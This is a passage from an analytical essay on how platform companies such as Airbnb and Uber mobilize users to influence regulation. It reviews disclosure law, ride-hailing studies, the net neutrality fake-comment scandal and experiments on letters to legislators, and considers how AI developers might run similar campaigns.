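Eric Meyerson rented out a guest cottage in San Francisco to help pay for his mother-in-law's assisted living. It brought in about $15,000 a year, which Proposition F would have cut sharply. He joined a group of hosts who campaigned separately from Airbnb and wrote an essay against the measure. More than 100,000 people read it, in an election with about 200,000 voters. He disliked Airbnb's advertising and said many of his fellow hosts were unhappy with the company. "We were doing it for ourselves," he told the news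 site Splinter. Other hosts met the editorial board of the *San Francisco Chronicle*, which came out against the measure.

Meyerson's activism is hard to attribute to Airbnb's organizers. A few dozen hosts seem to have organized themselves, as his group did, while Airbnb says it brought several hundred to protests and hearings. These figures come from different people and don't count quite the same thing, but they suggest that Airbnb greatly enlarged a campaign that some hosts would have fought anyway.

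Defenders can also appeal to the right to petition the government, which the US Constitution protects. Citizens keep this right even when someone else suggests the idea, supplies the wording or pays for their travel. Unions and charities also give their members form letters to send. According to *Grassroots for Hire*, unions and advocacy groups came to hire the same consultants as companies, although only the largest and richest groups could afford them.

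Some scholars define astroturfing in a way that supports the defenders. *List of Key Terms*, a glossary for the study of lobbying, accepts that a grassroots campaign may need funding, as long as it appeals to an interest or belief that people already hold. An astroturf campaign deceives or pays many of its participants, and in extreme cases uses the names of people who never agreed. Meyerson's group clearly counts as grassroots under this definition, as do most of Airbnb's recruits, who had rental income to protect and received no pay for testifying. Yates himself says that the hosts were genuine and free to make up their own minds, and he places the clubs somewhere between fake grassroots and ordinary civic groups.

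Defenders also argue that users would otherwise go unheard. Taxi owners and hotels have trade associations, and hotel workers have unions, but nobody represents people who sometimes need a ride or rent out a room. When New York's mayor proposed a cap on ride-hailing cars in 2015, Uber's coalition included drivers and members of minority groups. Splinter reported that some of its supporters rallied outside public housing projects and called the yellow cab system classist and racist. The taxi industry had little reason to raise that complaint with city hall.

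The same argument is less convincing when companies make it on their users' behalf. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told The Conversation that its couriers value flexible hours "because they tell us everyday." That may be true, but a company is an unreliable source on what its workers want when the alternative is paying them as employees.

Several former Airbnb organizers defended their work, saying that hosts at a public hearing were more open than lobbyists behind closed doors, and that someone who learns how to address a city council can later use the skill against Airbnb. Yates replies that Airbnb also kept lobbying behind closed doors. His interviewees also struggled to name any change the company had made in response to hosts' organizing.

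The argument about unheard users is also weak because the people on the other side may be scattered too. Tenants who lose an apartment to tourists don't have a trade association either. One former organizer, whom Yates calls Kate, thought a contest between hired professionals and "random community activists" was not democratic. Her complaint is about how unequal the two sides were, so it applies even if the hosts were sincere.

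### Whether users know who is asking

Users mostly know which company is contacting them, as Airbnb's hosts and Uber's riders did. Walker told Splinter that many of these companies had learned not to hide their campaigns from their users.

Lawmakers may not know that a company organized a campaign. A former organizer in Britain and Ireland told Yates that politicians and the public "absolutely" mistook the hosts' campaigns for spontaneous ones. Community Organisers, a British charity that promotes local organizing, worries that officials will respond to corporate lobbying as if it were a real grassroots campaign. Companies sometimes encourage the mistake. A Coinbase executive called Stand With Crypto a "grassroots, organic bottom-up effort" when her company launched it, according to Blockworks' *Stand With Crypto PAC launches*.

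### Whether users agreed to political use of their data

Hosts gave Airbnb their phone numbers to rent out rooms, and the company used the numbers to recruit campaigners. Organizers then kept notes on the hosts' lives, sometimes in software made for election campaigns. Before Portland, Oregon, let Uber carry passengers, the company gave away ice cream there and used the delivery records to recruit people who would press local officials, Walker wrote.

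Yates doubts that many users realize they have agreed to receive political messages. He is probably right, though he inferred this rather than surveying users. A company's terms of service may well allow such messages, but few people read the terms. This is less of a problem for Stand With Crypto, because people who join an advocacy group expect it to contact them about politics.

European law is probably stricter than the company's own terms. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that collects personal data for one purpose generally can't use it for an incompatible one. The regulation also gives extra protection to data that reveals political opinions, and an organizer's note that a host opposes a rental cap might count as such data. Yates thinks some of these campaigns probably broke the law and wants data protection authorities to investigate, but he cites no ruling against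 a company.

AI developers would face a harder version of this problem. Airbnb had to ask hosts about their illnesses and money troubles, whereas people tell chatbots such things unprompted. A developer that searched users' conversations for sympathetic stories could find them much faster than Airbnb did, but it would risk a scandal that could turn users against it. Sending every American account the same notice would avoid most of that risk.

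### What disclosure law requires

The US federal Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbyists to report their direct efforts to influence officials. It does not require a separate account of what a company spends on getting the public to write to officials. An AI developer could therefore show an appeal to all its American users without telling Congress what the campaign cost.

Some states require more disclosure. Yates presents Washington State as a model and says that California and Canada have working rules to a lesser extent. Washington requires sponsors of public campaigns on legislation to register and report their spending once it passes a threshold. Canada's federal law requires registered lobbyists to disclose whether they use grassroots appeals, but not how much they spend on them.

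The European Union's Transparency Register also counts grassroots campaigns as lobbying. Companies generally do not have to register, but they must do so to meet senior officials. The register covers only lobbying of EU institutions, so it did not cover Airbnb's campaigns in Barcelona and Berlin.

Yates (2024) proposes in *A raised platform* that companies report grassroots spending as a separate category and name the civic groups they support. A minimum spending threshold would exempt small citizens' campaigns. Defenders of company-backed campaigns have little reason to object, since genuine support should last even after people learn who paid to organize it. However, disclosure would not reveal how supporters were selected. A register can show that Airbnb paid for a club's buses, but not that its organizers avoided every landlord with several apartments.

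### Where the three views part

The platform power account and these two rival views lead to different predictions on five questions. None of this scholarship was about AI safety rules, so the last two rows extend its reasoning to them.

| Question | Users' loyalty is the source of power | The company's organizing is the source | Users speak for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does mobilization change law? | Yes, and fear of users can be enough without a campaign | Yes, if the company organizes better than its opponents | Yes, if users have a lot to lose |
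| Can lawmakers tell real support from manufactured support? | They may not need to, because the users are voters either way | Often not, unless the sponsor has to disclose its part | Usually, because they can talk to the people who write |
| When do campaigns fail? | When users lose trust in the company or start to think as citizens | When someone exposes the sponsor or opponents organize too | When the rule costs users little |
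| Do AI users agree with AI developers? | Probably, while they depend on the product and trust its maker | The users whom developers put forward will | Only about rules that would make the product worse for them |
| Are open-source developers a separate force? | A weak one, unless many voters depend on their models | Only if they pay for their own organizing | Yes, because they have their own work to protect |

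## Whether mobilizing riders changed ride-hailing law

All three accounts accept that mobilizing users can change the law, but they differ on when it works. Ride-hailing is a good test because nearly every American state legalized it within a few years, and Uber asked riders for help in only some of them. Wen and colleagues compared the states and describe their results as the first systematic evidence on user mobilization. States where Uber mobilized riders legalized ride-hailing sooner, as the company wanted, but also adopted stricter safety rules, which it had opposed.

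### How the study measured campaigns and laws

Uber and Lyft usually entered a city without asking permission and argued that taxi rules did not apply to technology companies. Between 2009 and 2019, 64 cities responded with a total of 130 bans. The companies asked state governments for laws that would legalize ride-hailing and preempt the cities' rules.

Wen and colleagues followed all 50 states from 2012, when Uber launched UberX, to 2019. Each state in each year is one observation, which gives 400 "state-years." They counted a state as having legalized ride-hailing once its legislature first passed a law allowing it. By 2019, 49 states had done so.

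For each state and year, the researchers recorded mobilization as a yes or no, based on whether the companies asked users to sign an online petition to the state government. About a tenth of the state-years had such a campaign, and Uber organized all of them. The data exclude petitions to city governments, so they leave out Uber's 2015 fight with the mayor of New York City.

To measure how strict a state was, they counted how many of four safety rules it had. The taxi industry favored all four, and ride-hailing companies opposed them:

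- insurance above the level that ride-hailing companies had agreed with insurers in March 2015 (10 states by 2019)
- fingerprint checks on drivers (5 states)
- a commercial license on top of the ordinary driving license (10 states)
- a yearly vehicle inspection by a third party (14 states)

The count starts only when a state legalizes ride-hailing, so the results on strictness come from 220 state-years.

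For comparison, the researchers measured direct lobbying as the ride-hailing companies' share of a state's registered lobbyists, which averaged 0.72 percent. They also adjusted for other likely influences on the law, including taxi protests, taxi industry lobbyists, local bans, party control, income and what neighboring states had done.

### Faster legalization and stricter rules

| | Petition campaign that year | One standard deviation more lobbying |
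|---|---|---|
| Rate of legalization | 4.7 times as high | 1.45 times as high |
| Number of safety rules | 1.76 times as many | 0.80 times as many |

These results come from coefficients in the statistical models. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives a multiplier. Mobilization has a coefficient of 1.555 for legalization, which gives a multiplier of about 4.7 (e^1.555), and 0.563 for safety rules, which gives about 1.76 (e^0.563). The lobbying multipliers are for an increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between state-years. That is 0.76 percentage points, so each lobbying coefficient is first multiplied by 0.76. The coefficient of 0.489 for legalization gives about 1.45 (e^(0.489 × 0.76)), and the coefficient of −0.294 for safety rules gives about 0.80 (e^(−0.294 × 0.76)).

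The figures in the first column look much larger than those in the second because they compare a campaign with no campaign at all, while the second column compares somewhat more lobbying with somewhat less. Measured the same way as lobbying, an increase of one standard deviation in mobilization would go with about 1.6 times the rate of legalization, which is close to the figure for lobbying. The increase in safety rules is small in absolute terms, since the average state had fewer than one of the four. A simpler version of the analysis put the difference at about half a rule.

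Lobbying was associated with the results companies wanted on both measures, while mobilization was associated with them on only one. Wen and colleagues suggest that platforms may owe their power less to mobilizing the public than to expensive work behind the scenes. This challenges Culpepper and Thelen's theory of platform power but doesn't refute it, since they think politicians may give way before a company asks its users to do anything.

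The number of people who signed made no measurable difference to either outcome. Uber had closed its petition sites by the time of the study, so the researchers took their counts from archived web pages and news reports, which often gave only a round figure such as "more than 10,000." Such poor data could hide a real effect, but if the result is right, a company gains little by increasing a petition from 20,000 names to 200,000.

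Uber's petition campaigns peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, while the number of its lobbyists kept growing. In 2016 it had 370 lobbyists in 44 states, according to a National Employment Law Project analysis reported by The Nation. Wen and colleagues think Uber may have learned that mobilizing riders had a downside. Another explanation is that the average state legalized ride-hailing around 2015, so Uber had less to petition for.

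### Four explanations for the extra safety rules

Wen and colleagues considered four reasons why a campaign for legalization might also bring stricter rules. Their evidence supports three of them to varying degrees.

One explanation is that a petition reminds legislators that voters are watching, so they try to please voters on safety as well as on legalization. If so, legislators should respond more when control of the legislature is in doubt, and they did. The estimates imply that where one party held 60 percent of the seats, a campaign was associated with about 6 times the rate of legalization and 1.9 times as many safety rules. Where one party held 80 percent, the rate of legalization was only about 2.5 times as high, and the number of safety rules hardly differed. Party competition made no significant difference to the results for lobbying.

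Publicity is another possible reason. A mass campaign attracts reporters, who may also write about assaults and crashes. The researchers counted news articles about riders' safety in each state and found that campaigns did worse in states with more of these articles. Where there were none, a campaign was associated with about 6.5 times the rate of legalization. At about 33 articles, a campaign was no longer associated with faster legalization, and its association with safety rules had grown from 1.6 times the rate to about 3 times. However, the articles date from the year before each campaign, so the campaign can't have caused them. The result is good evidence that mobilizing riders is risky when safety is already in the news, but it doesn't show that campaigns cause such coverage.

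Companies in a weak position might also have accepted extra rules, such as fingerprinting, in return for legalization. Wen and colleagues reject this explanation because mobilization went with about three times as many rules even when they counted only those passed after legalization. But in that same analysis more lobbying also went with more rules, whereas in the main analysis it went with fewer. Both estimates may rest on a small number of late laws.

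Finally, riders may have asked for things Uber didn't want. In 54 percent of the campaigns, they could edit the message, and these campaigns were associated with 2.1 times as many safety rules. Where riders could send only Uber's text, the figure was 1.2 times, statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Both kinds of campaign were associated with faster legalization, so a company might conclude that it shouldn't let riders edit the message.

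The evidence doesn't fully support that advice. The researchers had none of the messages and don't know whether riders mentioned fingerprints or insurance. The difference between 2.1 and 1.2 could be due to chance. Uber may also have allowed editing in states that already differed from the rest. Wen and colleagues call this evidence "suggestive," which seems right.

### Whether the campaigns caused either result

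Uber chose where to mobilize riders, presumably picking states where a bill was moving or the legislature looked hostile. Such a state might have legalized ride-hailing soon, with strict conditions, even without a petition. This would also explain why the existence of a petition mattered but its size did not.

The researchers tried to reduce the distortion from hidden reasons for Uber's campaigns by using an instrument, something that makes a campaign more likely but has no other connection with ride-hailing law. Their instrument was protests by Airbnb hosts, which they identified from Airbnb's policy account on Twitter. Airbnb and Uber expanded in the same years, mostly in large cities, and ran into similar trouble with regulators. The researchers first used the protests to predict where Uber would mobilize riders. They then added the part of Uber's behavior that the protests did not predict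 to their main models, as a control for those hidden reasons.

The protests predict campaigns, nearly tripling the odds of one (coefficient 1.069, standard error 0.376). But the prediction is a little weak by the usual standard. Squaring the ratio of the coefficient to its standard error gives about 8, and economists often want at least 10, although that rule of thumb comes from simpler models. The prediction also leaves out taxi protests, which correlate more closely with Uber's campaigns than any other variable in the study.

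Host protests may well have another connection with ride-hailing law, too. Wen and colleagues argue that Airbnb dealt with different bills and committees, but a legislature that distrusts new technology companies might provoke both Airbnb's hosts and Uber's riders, then pass strict rules for both industries. The researchers acknowledge that legislative outcomes for the two industries could be linked and say that for this reason they "do not make causal claims." They also had no instrument for lobbying, so the favorable results for lobbyists could mean that companies hired more lobbyists in friendly states.

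A state can legalize ride-hailing only once, so a standard model would drop each state after it legalized. The legalization model instead keeps all 400 state-years, including about 220 in which ride-hailing was already legal, and apparently treats each of those as a new legalization. The 4.7 is therefore hard to interpret as a speed. A simpler model of whether ride-hailing was legal in a given year gave a result in the same direction, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

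### When riders and companies want different things

Wen and colleagues conclude from this pattern that mobilization helps a company when its users share its goals and hurts it when they don't. Riders and Uber both wanted ride-hailing to be legal, but they differed on safety rules. In a 2016 survey, 76 percent of riders considered measures such as insurance and driver registration essential. Two years earlier, Uber had told its users in Illinois that an insurance requirement would raise prices and "protect the taxi monopoly."

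The researchers give similar examples from other industries. Students at for-profit colleges helped fight the Obama administration's restrictions on their schools, although many worried about how the schools treated them. In 2019 Amazon recruited warehouse workers to defend its working conditions online, and other employees replied with complaints.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing their results and didn't test it directly. They had no measure of what riders wanted in each state. If the explanation is right, an AI developer takes a risk by asking users to oppose a whole safety bill, because users may dislike the parts that could slow down a product but like the independent audits.

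Austin, Texas, came close to a direct test in 2016, when Uber and Lyft forced a public vote on the city's fingerprinting rule. They spent more than $8 million on the campaign, lost 56 percent to 44, and stopped serving the city. They returned in 2017 after Governor Greg Abbott signed a state law that prevented cities from imposing stricter rules than the state's.

### New York City in 2015 and 2018

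New York City considered almost the same restriction twice, three years apart. In 2015, Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit Uber's growth to 1 percent while the city studied congestion (Lemire, 2015). Uber then had 25,000 cars in the city, compared with 13,000 yellow taxis. The cap would have let it add about 200 drivers by August 2016, according to *De Blasio Wants To Save NYC From An Uber "Flood"* (Whitford, 2015).

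Uber added a "de Blasio's Uber" feature to its app. Riders who opened it saw "NO CARS — SEE WHY" and a link to a petition against the cap. Uber also offered free rides to a rally at City Hall on June 30. The mayor and the City Council received 17,000 emails opposing the plan. A spokesman for the mayor called the feature the latest of Uber's "ugly and disingenuous tactics," CBS News' *Uber App Debuts 'De Blasio' Feature To Rip Possible Vehicle Limits* (2015) reported. De Blasio dropped the cap that July, and the city agreed with Uber to wait for a traffic study.

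Walker, in *The Uber-ization of Activism*, thinks the riders decided the outcome. He believes de Blasio could have expected advertising and lobbying, but that the in-app campaign surprised him. Yet few riders took part. Uber had 2 million members in the city, according to WNYC's *To Fight City Hall, Uber Plays to Race* (2015), so even if every email came from a different member, fewer than 1 in 100 sent one.

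Uber also spent $3 million on advertisements, some of which argued that the cap would hurt New Yorkers who weren't white. WNYC noted that several of Uber's consultants had run a similar television campaign against de Blasio over charter schools the year before. He had backed down then too, even though the consultants had no app for mobilizing riders.

Opinion polls can't separate the effect of Uber's app from that of its advertisements, because voters saw both at the same time. In a Quinnipiac University poll published by Fox Business' *Poll* a few weeks after the fight, only 18 percent of the city's voters thought the efforts to limit Uber were in the city's best interest. Sixty-five percent attributed them to campaign contributions from the taxi industry, as Uber had alleged in its advertisements. De Blasio's disapproval rating rose from 40 percent in May to a record 44 percent, Fortune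 (2015) reported, but his approval rating was 44 percent both times. The campaign may have hurt him a little, but other events in those three months could also explain the change.

By 2018 Uber could reach many more New Yorkers. It emailed nearly 5 million of them to warn of higher prices, longer waits and worse service outside Manhattan, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New York City votes to cap Uber, Lyft vehicle licenses*. On August 8 the City Council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing new licenses for ride-hailing vehicles for a year. The city had about 80,000 of these vehicles, making 17 million trips a month, according to Fleishman's (2018) *New York Freezes Ride-Sharing Vehicles, Orders Minimum Wage for Uber, Lyft Drivers*. The freeze exempted wheelchair-accessible cars and came with a minimum pay rule, which the New York City Mayor's Office (2018) expected to raise drivers' take-home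 pay by about 20 percent, or more than $6,000 a year. The city later extended the freeze.

Riders had about the same interest in short waits both times, so their agreement with Uber can't explain why the company won in 2015 and lost in 2018. The opposition to Uber had changed by 2018. Ride-hailing now visibly added to the city's traffic, and the New York Taxi Workers Alliance said six drivers had killed themselves within a few months as their incomes fell. Its members demonstrated repeatedly outside City Hall. Gothamist's *New York City Council Passes Year-Long Cap On Uber* (2018) quotes the transportation expert Bruce Schaller, who had opposed the first cap and supported the second, and reports that the council's speaker, Corey Johnson, admitted the council had been wrong in 2015.

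Gothamist also thought that Uber fought less forcefully the second time, so it remains possible that money or effort decided both contests. But the 2018 vote is strong evidence that a large base of riders is not enough to win, and it fits Seidl's argument that the broader coalition wins.

### London's petition

On September 22, 2017, Transport for London refused to renew Uber's license. It cited the company's approach to reporting serious crimes, how it obtained drivers' medical certificates and background checks, and its use of software that could hide its cars from regulators. Uber launched a petition the same day. More than 850,000 people signed, equal to about a quarter of the app's 3.5 million London users, although people anywhere could sign.

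Prime Minister Theresa May called the decision disproportionate, but she had no authority to reverse it. Transport for London answers to the city's mayor, Sadiq Khan, who supported the refusal. Within days, Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, published an apology for the company's mistakes.

Uber kept operating while it appealed. In June 2018 a magistrates' court gave it a 15-month license with conditions. By then Uber accepted that the original refusal had been right, but argued that it had since changed its management and its reporting of crimes. Transport for London refused again in November 2019, after finding that unauthorized drivers had used other people's accounts for at least 14,000 trips. A court granted Uber an 18-month license in September 2020, and Transport for London granted it a 30-month license in March 2022.

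Neither users nor money clearly decided the outcome in London. Uber had to be "fit and proper" to hold a license, and a petition or an advertisement could not show that it was. The signatures may have made officials more willing to let the company reform, but Uber offered the court changes to its own conduct. An AI developer would face a similar problem if a regulator suspended a model for being dangerous, since users could show that they wanted it back but not that it was safe.

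### Proposition 22 in California

California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 5 in 2019, which would have made many drivers and couriers employees. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies responded with Proposition 22, a ballot measure to keep them as contractors with minimum earnings and some benefits. About 59 percent of voters approved it on November 3, 2020.

The companies spent more than $200 million, about ten times as much as their opponents and a record for a California ballot measure at the time. They also advertised in Uber's app. Uber threatened to leave the state during the campaign, according to Good Authority's interview with Thelen, who presented the measure as an example of a company appealing directly to the public to get around existing law.

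Riders had good reason to side with Uber, because fares might rise and cars might become scarcer if drivers became employees. In this respect, Proposition 22 is consistent with the idea that mobilization works when the company and its users want the same thing. Drivers who wanted employment rights had the most to lose, and riders greatly outnumbered them.

Even so, money probably mattered more in California than it had in New York in 2015. The companies needed about 8.5 million votes for a majority, many of them from people who seldom or never used the apps, and television could reach those people when in-app notices could not. Riders' attachment to Uber hadn't stopped the legislature from passing Assembly Bill 5 a year earlier, and the companies got their own law only after an expensive campaign. No one can tell from the vote how the measure would have done with only the app notices or only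 the advertisements.

Opponents challenged Proposition 22 in court. A judge ruled it unconstitutional in August 2021, an appeals court largely reversed that ruling in March 2023, and the California Supreme Court upheld the measure in July 2024. Under a 2025 deal, one state law gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionize while remaining contractors, and another reduced the insurance that Uber and Lyft had to carry.

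### What Uber did in New York in 2026

Uber still asks riders to contact lawmakers, but in New York State this year the request was a small part of its effort. The company wanted to lower its insurance costs by limiting what people injured in car crashes could recover. It emailed riders and drivers to warn that fares could rise and urged them to write to their legislators. In the first half of the year, Uber and Citizens for Affordable Rates, a group it funded, reported $13.8 million in lobbying expenses, according to Streetsblog (2026). Most of this paid for advertising to the public. The group spent another $11.97 million supporting the primary campaign of Governor Kathy Hochul, who had proposed the changes. The state's trial lawyers, who opposed the changes, paid their lobbying firms $715,000.

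The legislature passed two of the three main changes. It narrowed the definition of "serious injury" and barred drivers who were mostly at fault for a crash from recovering damages. Hochul dropped the third, which concerned how several defendants share the cost of an injury.

Riders' interests were mixed. They might get cheaper fares, but a rider hurt in a crash might lose the right to sue for pain and suffering. The study of the states suggests that a company would run into trouble if it mobilized people with mixed interests, yet Uber got most of what it wanted. An Albany insider told Streetsblog that the public has less influence over issues that are hard to understand. Riders who don't know what they stand to lose are unlikely to turn against the company, and most AI users probably know as little about the details of a safety framework.

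## Whether lawmakers can tell real support from manufactured support

The number of people who signed Uber's petitions made no measurable difference to state law. One possible reason is that officials can't easily tell how much real support a large number of messages represents. In 2017, for example, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American internet providers, received more than 22 million comments on net neutrality, about 18 million of which were fake.

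The net neutrality rules barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and apps, and from charging companies more for faster delivery, as Arbel explains in *New York Attorney General* (2021). Supporters feared that without the rules, providers would favor their own services or whoever paid most. Providers said the rules would discourage investment.

### The 2014 campaign and the 2015 order

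A federal court struck down an earlier version of the net neutrality rules in January 2014. That May the FCC's chairman, Tom Wheeler, proposed a replacement that might have let internet providers sell faster delivery. Advocacy groups, including Fight for the Future and Free Press, organized an "Internet Slowdown Day" on September 10. Netflix, Reddit, Etsy, Kickstarter and thousands of other sites displayed a spinning loading icon and asked visitors to contact officials. The FCC received nearly 4 million comments. In November President Barack Obama called for the strictest option, regulating broadband much like telephone service, and the FCC adopted it 3 to 2 in February 2015.

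The same five commissioners served throughout, so a change of membership can't explain why the final order was stronger than Wheeler's first proposal. The campaign probably helped, but Obama's statement may have mattered more, and the court's ruling had already made the weaker options harder to defend.

### Who wrote the 22 million comments

By 2017 Republicans held the majority at the FCC. The new chairman, Ajit Pai, who had voted against the 2015 order, proposed to repeal it. Websites repeated their protest in July, and the FCC received large numbers of comments on both sides. It voted 3 to 2 for repeal in December.

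New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated the comments and published her findings in May 2021. Her report opens with a comment supporting repeal in the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years before the FCC received it, according to beSpacific's *Fake Comments*.

About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign by Broadband for America, a coalition of large internet providers and trade groups. It paid $4.2 million for them, or roughly 50 cents each. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) describes how the coalition hired six lead generators, which are companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. These companies were supposed to offer prizes such as gift cards and ask the people who signed up to support repeal. Instead, they attached real people's names to comments without their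 consent. The campaign also sent about half a million fake letters to Congress.

Even if the lead generators had done their job honestly, the comments would have been weak evidence of public opinion. Someone who agrees to a political statement while trying to win a gift card has consented, but may not care about the subject.

On the other side, a 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments in favor of net neutrality under invented names, nearly as many as the industry produced with a budget of millions. Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* reports that investigators could not identify who was behind the remaining fake comments.

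Three of the lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. That is about what the industry had spent on the comments. Law&Crime reported that James did not find that the broadband companies had broken New York law, but said their conduct raised "serious concerns."

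### Why the count did not matter

About 4 million of the comments were genuine, and anyone could have found out what their senders thought. Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, later identified roughly 800,000 comments that were not copies of a form letter and found that 99.7 percent of them opposed repeal. People who write to the FCC are not a cross-section of the public, but these commenters cared enough to write something of their own. The FCC's majority voted for repeal despite their opposition.

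A federal agency has to consider the arguments in the comments it receives, but it doesn't have to count them like votes, and the commissioners don't face elections. The fake comments made the genuine opposition easier to dismiss. Because they supported both positions, as the Federalist Society points out, each side could call the other's numbers fraudulent. When nobody trusts the count, officials can follow their own judgment, which helps the side they already favor. The broadband coalition seems to have wanted something similar. According to the attorney general's report, it hoped to give Pai cover for a repeal he already supported.

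Elected politicians were somewhat more responsive. In May 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to reverse the repeal, with three Republicans joining the Democrats, but the House never voted on it.

The FCC restored the rules in April 2024, again with a Democratic majority. A federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, ruling that the law doesn't allow the FCC to regulate broadband this way. That left the country without a federal net neutrality rule, although California and several other states have their own. Over ten years, the rule has changed with the party controlling the FCC and with court decisions, and the number of comments explains very little of those changes.

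### Experiments on contact with legislators

Field experiments can show how a few genuine messages affect an elected legislator, which the net neutrality record can't. Researchers randomly choose which legislators hear from constituents, then compare their votes with those of the other legislators.

The political communication scholar Daniel Bergan published the first of two such experiments in 2009. It took place in New Hampshire, where advocacy groups were supporting a bill on smoke-free workplaces. Supporters emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators, who were then about 20 percentage points more likely to vote the way the groups wanted. Each received only about three emails, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that reviews this research. So few emails may have had this effect because a New Hampshire legislator represents only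 about 3,000 people. A member of Congress received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, so three more would have gone unnoticed.

Bergan suspected that phone calls would work better than email, according to his conclusion reposted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009). *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2014) describes a test of calls that he and Richard Cole ran in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for a bill that required schools to have anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm phoned people in the chosen legislators' districts and read them a script on behalf of a named nonprofit. If someone agreed to support the bill, the caller immediately connected them to the legislator's office. The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each chosen legislator over two weeks, and none to the control group.

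Legislators in the groups assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. This is smaller than the effect of email in New Hampshire, but the bills and legislatures differed too much for a fair comparison. Sixty-five calls did no better than 22, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference. Bergan (2015) suggests that state legislators hear so little about most bills that a handful of calls may be enough.

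The Michigan callers had not planned to contact anyone that day. Consultants phoned them, explained the bill from one side and told them what to say, much as Uber does for riders through its app. The calls still worked, so legislators either didn't notice that someone had organized them or didn't mind. This supports the view that organized citizens are real constituents and that politicians treat them as such. But it also supports critics who think organizers can produce pressure where little existed, because the callers had no connection to the bill before consultants phoned them.

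Both bills were fairly obscure, and Bergan expects smaller effects on heavily publicized or partisan issues. An AI safety bill might start out as obscure as the bullying bill, but a developer's campaign against it would attract attention and probably an opposing campaign.

*Writing Your Representatives* uses the two experiments to estimate that changing the outcome of a vote in Congress takes about 2.2 million messages. A developer with tens of millions of American users might be able to get them to send that many. However, the estimate assumes that each message adds the same pressure, which doesn't fit what happened in Michigan. The essay also warns against applying the estimate to giant campaigns.

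*The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, describes four experiments testing whether three lobbyists' expertise influenced legislators in two states. None found an effect. The results aren't conclusive, because the experiments tested only brief contact and lobbyists usually build relationships over years. But they are a reason for caution about Wen and colleagues' favorable results for lobbying.

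### How congressional staff weigh letters

Members of Congress rarely read the mail themselves. Their staff decide what to pass on, and Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, studied how they do it. In 2016 the researchers surveyed 101 senior staff members. They asked each one to imagine receiving letters about a bill and randomly varied the number of letters, how similar the wording was and who had sent them. The staff answered on a scale from 1 to 4, with these averages:

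| Letters received | How likely to mention them to the member | How much weight in advice | How representative of constituents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 letters | 2.08 | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| 20 letters | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2.38 |
| 200 letters | 3.44 | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Different wording | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.32 |
| Similar wording | 2.59 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Increasing the number of letters from two to 20 clearly changed staff's answers to all three questions. Increasing it from 20 to 200 made staff somewhat more likely to mention the letters, but had no statistically significant effect on the other two answers. A company would therefore gain more by sending 20 letters to every office than by sending thousands to a few.

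Letters with similar wording scored about half a point lower on the first two questions than varied ones, but staff considered them just as representative. Staff seem to have discounted the similar letters because copying a letter takes so little effort, and apparently not because they thought the letters were fake.

Staff also judged letters by who sent them. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) used the same survey and found that 62 percent of staff considered letters from employees of a large local company at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. Only 34 percent thought so of letters from ordinary constituents, and 29 percent of letters from members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Each percentage comes from a group of only 17 to 36 staff, and fewer than one in ten of those invited took the survey. Still,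 the gap is large, and it is odd because employees with a stake in a bill are not typical voters. An AI developer might get more attention by asking its business customers to have their employees write letters than by asking people who use its chatbot at home to write.

Henderson and colleagues also interviewed 18 senior staff members about what happens to real mail. Offices record calls, letters and emails in a database by topic and position, and many use the contact details to exclude people who live elsewhere. In the House, mass emails from advocacy campaigns arrive through a separate channel, which makes them easy to set aside. One chief of staff recalled replying to a constituent who then insisted he had never written, apparently because he had forgotten signing a form email.

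An address check would exclude petition signers from abroad, but it would not catch letters forged in the names of real local residents, like those the lead generators produced. None of these checks would show that a company had chosen and coached a sincere witness, as Airbnb did with its hosts.

Staff can also ask people what they want. Henderson and colleagues found that offices often contact businesses, civic associations and interest groups for their views on a bill. This protects staff against fake mail, but it favors groups they already know. Offices rarely commission polls, even though polls can change votes. Washington Monthly noted an experiment by Daniel Butler and David Nickerson in which New Mexico legislators voted differently after receiving poll results from their districts.

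Most senior staff told the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, that form messages had at least some influence on an undecided lawmaker. They rated personal emails higher. According to Public Citizen's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence*, 88 percent of staff said personal emails had influence, though only 19 percent said they had a lot. Staff have an obvious reason to say they listen to constituents, so the ranking of personal emails above form messages is more believable than the percentages.

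Sending state legislators more messages may make them less responsive. Cluverius (2017), in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, argues that email has made contacting legislators so easy that volume is a poor sign of how much people care. In his survey of state legislators, message volume had no effect on how they responded to prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones. The Public Affairs Council, an association for corporate lobbyists, reported the finding under the headline "High-Volume Messaging 'No Longer Works.'"

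This seems to conflict with the New Hampshire experiment, in which emails about a minor bill changed votes. Scale probably explains the difference, since three emails may look like ordinary correspondence, but 3,000 are obviously a campaign.

### Letters written by AI

Varied wording no longer shows that people put some thought into their letters, because language models can now produce thousands of different letters for almost nothing.

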